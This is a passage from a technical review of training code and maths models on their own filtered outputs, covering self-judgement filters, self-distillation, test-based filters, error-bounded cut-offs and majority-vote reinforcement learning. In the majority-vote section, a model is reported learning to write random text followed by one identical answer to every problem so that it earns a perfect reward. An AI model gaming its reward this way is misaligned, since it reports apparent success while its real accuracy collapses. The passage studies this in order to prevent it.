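The random choice is a good control because it keeps the code and the number of examples the same. P(YES) beat it by 3.6 points on HumanEval, or six problems out of 164. But in a separate run, the model wrote only one instruction for each piece of code, and training on these gave 75.6%. This should be almost the same as picking one of ten instructions at random, yet the results differ by three points. Much of the apparent benefit of P(YES) could be chance variation between training runs.

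Wu and colleagues also tried the more usual direction, in which the model wrote ten programs for each instruction and they used P(YES) to choose one for training. Compared with the starting model, HumanEval accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.7%, while MBPP accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.9%. These results show no clear overall gain, and without a comparison to randomly chosen programs, it is hard to say what the score contributed.

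Keeping more of the ten instructions made the model worse. HumanEval accuracy fell from 76.2% with the top instruction to 70.1% with the top three or top five, and MBPP accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.0% and then 61.9%. Lower-ranked instructions were probably wrong more often, although the model also trained on more of its own text with the larger sets.

### How unfiltered programs can help

In the ConSelf experiments, fine-tuning on one program for every problem lowered the average score by 1.6 to 3.6 points. But Zhang and colleagues at Apple got the opposite result with simple self-distillation, their name for fine-tuning a model on its raw outputs. It raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench v6 by 12.9 points, to 55.3%.

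The original model's accuracy ranged from 41.3% to 43.5% across the temperatures the researchers tried, and the trained model scored 11.8 points above the best of these results, so better sampling settings don't explain the gain. This version of the benchmark has only 131 problems, but accuracy also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on an earlier set of 374. The other five models in the study gained 2.1 to 7.5 points on the newer set.

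The way the researchers sampled the training programs seems to matter more than whether the programs worked. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they used a temperature of 1.6 and kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. From those, they kept the smallest group of top tokens that held at least 80% of the remaining probability. If the original model gives token v a probability of p(v), training on such samples pushes the model toward

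q(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/T) for the tokens that survive the cut, and q(v) = 0 for the rest.

At temperature 1 with no cut, q equals p, so training on the samples would change nothing on average. Adding a cut trains the model to avoid the unlikely tokens.

The effect depends on the position in the program. In a simplified simulation, the researchers modelled "locks", where only one token is right, and "forks", where several continuations are plausible. At a lock, the right token started with a probability of 0.75, and 15 wrong tokens shared the rest. Training on truncated samples raised the right token's probability to 0.948. For a program with three locks, sampling directly from these probabilities would get all three right 42% of the time before training and 85% after. At a fork, truncation kept five tokens, so the model could still try different approaches. No single temperature for the original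 model could produce both effects.

To test how much program quality mattered, the researchers sampled from the model at a temperature of 2 with no cut. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many others turned into nonsense partway through. Training on this data still raised pass@1 to 48.1%, although sampling from the trained model then required a cut. The explanation above doesn't fully account for this gain, because a perfect fit to these samples would only reproduce the original model at a higher temperature, and adjusting the temperature had gained only about one point. Still, the result shows that the model can improve without many correct programs in its training data.

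Several differences could explain why the ConSelf run went badly. It sampled at temperature 1, and the paper doesn't mention excluding improbable tokens, so training may not have taught the model to avoid them. It also did some filtering by keeping, for every problem, the program that agreed most with the others, which would reinforce common mistakes on problems the model couldn't solve. In the ConSelf tests, the model always chose the most probable token. That already rules out improbable tokens, so learning to avoid them would help less.

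The ConSelf models were also older, and their training examples were at most 2,048 tokens long, compared with 65,536 for simple self-distillation. Llama-3.1-8B started at 12.7% and still gained 3.5 points from simple self-distillation, so low initial ability is not a sufficient explanation.

Neither study changed these factors one at a time. The Apple researchers also didn't train a model on only the correct programs from their samples, and a correctness filter might have added to the gain. To test this, a researcher could draw one set of samples with Apple's settings, then train one model on the correct programs and another on a random subset of the same size.

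Training on raw programs had side effects in the smaller models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on mathematics problems from the 2024 AIME, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a version of HumanEval that asks for shell scripts. Llama-3.1-8B often answered mathematics questions with a block of code instead of a number. Removing the incorrect programs might not have prevented this, because all the training problems came from programming contests.

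### Using strict tests for training data

A developer who does need correct programs can address low purity by using a stricter standard for training data than for choosing answers. In *GenX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ranked programs with a continuous score when running the model, but accepted a program as training data only if it passed every test.

The ranking score needs no answer key. One model writes programs, another writes tests, and the software runs every program on every test. If P is a table with a 1 wherever a program passes a test and a 0 elsewhere, the method repeatedly updates the program scores c and the test scores t:

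c = P t / Σt, then t = Pᵀ c / Σc.

A program's score is the share of tests it passes, with more weight on high-scoring tests. A test scores highly if high-scoring programs pass it. Choosing the best of ten programs this way raised accuracy on introductory problems from 23.4% to 30.6%, about halfway to the ceiling of 38.0%.

The score would be risky as a training filter, because a wrong program and a wrong test that agree raise each other's scores. For training data, Wang and colleagues instead started with one correct program for each problem. The test-writing model generated inputs, and the researchers ran the correct program on them to get the expected outputs. This produced an average of 184 tests per problem, compared with about five in the original data set, APPS. The code model then wrote 40 to 160 programs per problem, depending on difficulty, and the researchers used the tests to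 choose which ones to keep.

The researchers measured the effect of the extra tests by training one model on programs that passed the original tests and another on programs that passed the larger set. More programs passed the original tests, but the model trained on them was slightly worse.

| Difficulty | Original tests, pass@1 | Larger set of tests, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 20.9% | 21.5% |
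| Interview | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Competition | 0.6% | 0.8% |

These differences are weak evidence because there are only 100 test problems at each level, but they suggest that a larger training set doesn't make up for the bugs that a small set of tests misses.

### Setting a cut-off with a limit on errors

When testing every program isn't practical, a developer can set a cut-off from a tested sample, as Chen and Li did. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, did this with average log-probability per token. They obtained test inputs by fuzzing, a technique that generates and mutates inputs to reach different parts of a program, and ran reference solutions to get the expected outputs. Their procedure then works as follows:

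1. For a possible cut-off, count the tested programs that it accepts and how many of those are wrong.
2. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the true error rate from these two counts.
3. Add an allowance for errors in the tests' own verdicts, which was 5 percentage points in the main experiments.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off for which the total stays within the target.

Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 30%, and a cut-off accepts 200 tested programs, 40 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 20%, but the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 27%. Adding the 5-point allowance brings the total to 32%, so this cut-off fails. If only 30 of the programs were wrong, the limit would be about 22% and the total 27%, so the cut-off would be acceptable.

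GPT-4o's error rate on APPS problems was 43.1% for all programs and 22.4% for those accepted with a target of 30%. The cut-off accepted programs for 33.7% of the problems. These figures imply that it accepted about 46% of the correct programs and 18% of the wrong ones. Jeong and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed at least 65% of the tests, but their results using pass@1 were almost the same.

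The researchers used the cut-off to decide when a model should answer and did not train on the accepted programs. Used as a training filter, the cut-off would discard more than half of the correct programs and still accept more than one wrong program in five. The guarantee applies only to new problems from the same source as the tested ones.

For CodeLlama-13B, no cut-off reached the target. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated scores, but the more likely cause is the order in which the scores rank the programs. Platt scaling wouldn't help, because it doesn't change that order. Gan, Liang and colleagues prove this for a related procedure in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026).

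The procedure supplies labels for training a judge. A 4-billion-parameter model reads the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and gives a renormalised probability of "SUCCESS". If the probability is below the cut-off, the procedure labels the attempt a failure. The judge then trains on these labels along with its original data. The procedure is meant to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no more than 10% of the labels are wrong.

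Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 512 attempts at 32 tasks contain much less information than 512 independent ones. Gan and colleagues therefore repeatedly draw whole tasks at random from the calibration data and recalculate the error rate each time. They accept a cut-off only if the error rate stays within the limit in nearly all draws. On one collection of web tasks, when the cut-off was set by a method that treated attempts as independent, the error rate exceeded a 20% limit in 17.5% of the draws instead of the intended 5%. The same could happen when a developer sets a cut-off using many programs for each of a few problems.

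Across six rounds of labelling, between 0% and 4.1% of the accepted labels were wrong, well below the 10% limit. In one case, the method labelled 262 of 914 web attempts as failures, and 0.8% of those labels were wrong. The benefit of training on the labels varied. On tool-use tasks, training on 296 new labels raised the share of attempts that the judge could reject within the error limit from 29.3% to 34.3%. After one round on the two collections of web tasks, that share rose by one percentage point on one and fell by one point on the other.

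These labels all marked attempts as failures, which is easier to get right in the web collections because most attempts there had failed. But training a model on its own programs requires programs that are very likely to be correct. Gan and colleagues could not find a cut-off for any of the seven collections that accepted successes with an error rate guaranteed to be at most 10%.

On their main collection of code repairs, they could not find a cut-off even for failures. A repair's success depended on hidden tests that did not appear in the record, and the judge's AUROC was 0.53 before training and at most 0.65 afterwards. The method would have labelled none of those repairs, leaving the judge with no new training data.

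## Training repeatedly on what the model approves

For a single round of filtering, a developer can set the score cut-off beforehand using a sample of tested programs. This is harder when the cycle repeats, because training changes the programs the model writes and, if the same model also scores them, how it scores them. A cut-off that worked in the first round may therefore not work in the third.

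### Filtering as reweighting

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe each round as a change to the model's own probabilities. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the model writes program c for problem x, and let r(x, c) be the chance that the filter accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

q(c | x) = p(c | x) × r(x, c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the share of the model's programs for x that the filter accepts. This is the same reweighting that defines the generation-verification gap, with the acceptance rate as the weight. Fine-tuning moves the model toward q, which becomes the starting distribution for the next round.

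In the earlier example, a filter accepts 80% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, on a problem where 10% of the model's programs are correct. If training reproduces the filtered distribution q exactly, 31% of the programs are correct after one round. If the judge always gives a particular program the same verdict, a second round changes nothing, because the model now writes only programs that the judge accepts. If each verdict is instead a fresh random draw with the same 80% and 20% chances, the odds that a program is correct quadruple every round, and the share of correct programs rises to 64% after the second round and 88% after the third.

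Most judges probably fall between these extremes. They accept certain wrong programs nearly every time, and repeated training makes those programs more common. A judge's error rate on the model's current programs can therefore rise even if the judge never changes.

### When a filter has no effect

The paper's main theorem concerns a judge that accepts all of a model's programs for a problem at the same rate, k. The share accepted, Z(x), is then also k, so

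q(c | x) = p(c | x) × k / k = p(c | x).

Training on the accepted programs is then equivalent to training on all of them, whether the filter accepts 100% or 5% of programs. A low acceptance rate therefore does not prove that a filter is removing the right ones.

The theorem applies to the mix of programs within each problem. If k is higher for easy problems than for hard ones, a filter applied to the whole pool still shifts the training data toward easy problems. The theorem also applies to filters other than self-judgement. A syntax check accepts everything once the model writes only valid code, and a perfect set of tests does so once the model writes only correct code. Self-judgement, however, may accept everything because the model approves of its own mistakes.

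A second theorem gives a condition under which self-filtered data stays close to externally filtered data. Suppose an external check accepts at least a share z of the model's programs for every problem. Let ε be the largest difference, for any program, between the model's acceptance rate and the external check's. Then

Σ |q_self(c | x) − q_external(c | x)| ≤ 2ε / z,

where the sum is over all programs c. The factor of two arises because the judge's errors affect both the weight of each program and the total that the weights are divided by. Each effect contributes at most ε / z. The published proof actually reaches a slightly looser bound, 2ε / (z − ε), but rearranging one step gives the stated result.

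A single bug that the judge confidently approves can push ε close to 1, which makes the bound useless. The same argument works if ε is instead the judge's average error over the programs the model actually writes. If the external check accepts 60% of the programs, and the judge accepts those plus another 5% that are wrong, about 92% of the self-filtered programs (60 out of 65) would pass the external check. If the external check accepts only 10% of the programs, the same error lowers that share to 67% (10 out of 15). If the model gets worse from round to round, the judge therefore has to become more accurate to keep the data equally clean.

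### Five rounds with four code models

Song, Cai and Zhao tested repeated training on SantaCoder, StarCoder2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Code Llama-7B. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. They compared five ways of selecting the programs:

- No filter accepts everything.
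- The compile check requires valid Python syntax.
- The quality check requires at least 50 tokens and limits repetition.
- The perplexity filter ranks 20,000 programs by the model's average log-probability per token and keeps the top quarter.
- The good-versus-bad filter adds the comment "# quality:" after each program, compares the model's probabilities for "good" and "bad" as the next word, and keeps the top quarter of 20,000 programs.

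The last score is closely related to P(True), but the prompt asks about quality in general and never mentions correctness.

The table shows percentage accuracy after five rounds. The first number in each cell is for HumanEval+ and the second is for MBPP+, the stricter version of the MBPP exercises.

| Filter | SantaCoder | StarCoder2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Code Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
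| Before training | 17.1 / 29.4 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 28.7 / 38.8 |
| None | 7.3 / 1.9 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 13.4 / 21.4 |
| Compile | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 17.1 / 9.0 |
| Quality | 6.1 / 6.9 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 11.0 / 13.2 |
| Perplexity | 6.1 / 3.2 | 8.5 / 11.4 | 8.5 / 10.1 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Good versus bad | 10.4 / 5.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 | 12.2 / 7.1 | 15.9 / 14.8 |

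Every model ended far below its starting accuracy, whichever filter the researchers used. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.8% to less than 1% in every run.

The paper concludes that models collapse fastest without a filter, that external checks slow the collapse, and that self-judgement works early on but later loses its effect. The final scores only partly support this. The good-versus-bad filter had the best HumanEval+ result for three of the four models. On MBPP+, average accuracy was highest without a filter, at 12.2%, compared with 8.6% for the good-versus-bad filter and 8.1% for the compile check.

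The external checks were also weak, because neither one tested whether a program gave the right answers. Code did fail less often with the compile check. In samples of 500 programs, the researchers' relaxed pass rate was 34.6% after five unfiltered rounds and 89.4% after ten rounds with the compile check. However, this rate counts programs as passing even if they stopped because they could not import a library. Only 4.0% and 11.4%, respectively, ran without an error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a filter based on unit tests would have worked.

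### Did approval rise as correctness fell?

According to the paper's abstract, the good-versus-bad filter approved programs more readily as their correctness declined. The reported acceptance rates cannot show this, because the filter kept exactly 25% of programs in every round.

The perplexity filter's acceptance rate sometimes rose as accuracy fell, but accuracy also fell when the rate barely changed. For SantaCoder, the acceptance rate rose from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth, while accuracy fell from 14.3% to 3.2% on MBPP+ and from 7.9% to 6.1% on HumanEval+. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the rate rose from 17.6% to 23.6% and HumanEval+ accuracy halved, but MBPP+ accuracy rose from 4.5% to 10.1%. For StarCoder2, the rate barely changed, even though accuracy fell on both benchmarks.

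The constant-acceptance theorem does not describe the good-versus-bad filter either, because that filter keeps only the top quarter of the programs, however high the scores become. The filter can still fail if the ranking stops reflecting correctness. The accepted programs are then wrong as often as the rejected ones, but the filter still narrows the training data to whatever style the model scores highly.

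### How much the experiment can show

Differences between the filters may be partly noise. The robustness checks used a single random seed, and scores varied considerably between rounds. SantaCoder's HumanEval+ accuracy with the good-versus-bad filter rose from 6.1% in round four to 10.4% in round five, a difference of seven problems. Its average over all five rounds was 8.5%, compared with 7.9% without a filter.

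Another test suggests the same. The researchers randomly reversed some of an external check's decisions. After five rounds, the model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score with no reversals, 4% with about 5% of decisions reversed, 18% with 10%, and 26% with 20%. Adding errors to a filter should not first lower the score and then raise it, so much of this variation is probably due to chance.

Much of the damage also came in the first round, before the model could judge programs written by its retrained version. One unfiltered round cut Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP+ accuracy from 58.2% to 26.7%, and one round with the compile check cut it to 4.5%. Such a fall is not inevitable, since simple self-distillation improved several models with one round of almost unfiltered training.

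The training losses suggest one possible cause. SantaCoder's loss was 0.06 in its first unfiltered round, which means it typically gave each token a probability of about 94%. Either the generated programs were very repetitive or the model had nearly memorised them, and either problem could harm the model regardless of the filter. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so stronger models with better training settings might behave differently.

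### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In reinforcement learning, the judge can change after every training step instead of once per round. The main studies of this problem use mathematics questions, and most of them use majority votes instead of self-judgement. The model answers a question several times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The model never judges whether that answer is correct, but the label still comes from the model being trained, so similar feedback can develop.

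Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and received a reward of 1 for every answer that matched the majority. At its peak, the model had roughly doubled its accuracy on held-out competition problems. When trained on two of the three problem sets, it matched the best results of training with the correct answers.

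On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. By the end, the model wrote what looked like random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This strategy earns a perfect score because identical answers always match the majority. Training on MATH, an easier set, also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

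### Keeping the labels fixed

Shafayat and colleagues also computed the majority answers once, using the original model, and kept those labels throughout training. Accuracy was similar to the best results with changing labels, and training was much more stable.

If the labels are fixed as the original model's majority answers, a model can't get a perfect reward by giving the same answer to every problem. A model that always answers "7" is rewarded only where the original majority answer was 7. If the labels were updated from the model's current answers, "7" would become the label for every problem. Fixed labels still contain the original model's mistakes, but the model can't add new ones by changing its answers.

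For code, this suggests having an earlier copy of the model judge the programs, or at least updating the judge less often than the writer. None of these studies tested that directly. A fixed judge would also face programs unlike those it judged well at the start, and training could lead the writer to make mistakes that the judge tends to accept. In *Mind the Gap*, even a larger, fixed verifier did not prevent the loss of variety over repeated rounds. DuST avoids relying on an unchecked judge by training the model's judgement on the results of running programs.

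Two other measures helped on DAPO. One was to hold back 1% of the problems, with their correct answers, and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same point, so a small sample was enough. The other was to train on only the easiest third of the problems. This prevented a collapse over three passes through the data, whether the researchers chose the problems by the model's true pass rate or by how strongly its answers agreed with each other, which doesn't require an answer key.

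### Why the rewards help at first

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and the later losses as sharpening, in which training makes answers that the model already prefers more likely. Suppose a share p of the model's answers agree with the majority, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The ideal update changes that share to

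p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, a majority of 60% grows to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Actual training steps produce only part of each increase. If the majority answer stays the same and each step makes enough progress, the model eventually gives that answer every time.

Sharpening helps when the original majority is right. If 60% of the model's answers to a problem are correct, accuracy on that problem rises toward 100%. But if 60% share the same mistake, accuracy falls to zero, even if the other 40% were correct. If every problem followed this pattern, training would at best match the accuracy of a majority vote over the original model's answers.

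In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a reward based on the model's own token probabilities. The training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct for only three problems. For the other 22, the model mostly became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

The researchers also compared five self-produced rewards on DAPO. All five improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Accuracy fell more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

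### Why small sets are safer

The number of problems also mattered. With 600 training steps, majority voting remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to a collapse on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can settle on answers to a few problems without changing how it approaches others. Once all its answers to a problem agree, they receive the same reward, so the problem no longer affects training. A larger set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers disagree, and the model may eventually learn a shortcut that makes them agree.

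One experiment trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the original majority answer was usually wrong. Using those wrong answers as labels still improved accuracy on two other sets of competition problems. The gain can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems, so the model may have learned something more general, such as how to present its final answer.

Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to improve more when trained with correct answers, so the time to collapse may indicate how much a model would gain from such training. The researchers say this measure doesn't require correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, and checking that does require them.

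### Self-checking as a reward

One of their experiments did use self-judgement. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base played the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. An answer can be hard to find, but checking it takes only basic arithmetic. The models wrote expressions, judged whether each was correct, and were trained using those judgements.

Both models did better than when the reward came from token probabilities. The accuracy of the verdicts fell at around step 200, apparently because the model was finding wrong answers that its own check accepted, but then recovered. True performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7B model started above 60% accuracy and ended above 80%.

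He and colleagues class this reward as external, since the rules of arithmetic determine whether an answer is right. But the model still produced the verdicts, and they were not always reliable. The base version of the 1.7B model improved with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both. The results may not carry over to code, which is harder to check by reading.

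### Correcting the most harmful labels

A developer could check only the labels likely to do the most damage instead of checking every answer. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied this with majority votes, mainly in mathematics. Training on the votes improved three Qwen3 models at first and then sharply reduced their accuracy. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training became stable. This is strong evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse, although removing them required an answer key.

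Some wrong labels matter more than others. In the training method they used, the model compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one less likely. The researchers calculate the advantages of all the answers once with the majority label and once with the correct one. They call the distance between the two lists of advantages the corrective advantage gap.

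Suppose four of eight answers agree on the same wrong result. If none of the other four is correct, the gap is about 2.8. It rises to 4.7 if one of them is correct and to 5.3 if three are. In the first case, the correct label gives all eight answers a reward of zero, so it only stops the model from learning the mistake. In the other two, the correct label also reinforces correct answers that the majority label would have discouraged.

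Correcting the labels with the largest gaps improved the models more than any other selection rule the researchers compared. Correcting randomly chosen labels still ended in a collapse. Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so they couldn't use it to choose labels in practice. The researchers therefore trained two small classifiers to predict the gap from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how much the answers agreed.

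The first classifier identifies majority labels that are probably right, and training uses those labels, weighted by their estimated reliability. The second selects the remaining problems with the largest predicted gaps, and a person or an external check labels them. Training excludes the rest. Each new label also helps train the classifiers, so they can adapt as the model changes.

With correct labels for 20% of the problems, this method consistently did better than majority voting alone on mathematics and logic tasks, and its results were much closer to those of training with correct labels for every problem. Wang, Lu and colleagues did not test it on code. A correct label for a coding problem would usually be a set of reliable tests, so a developer would still have to write tests for the selected problems.
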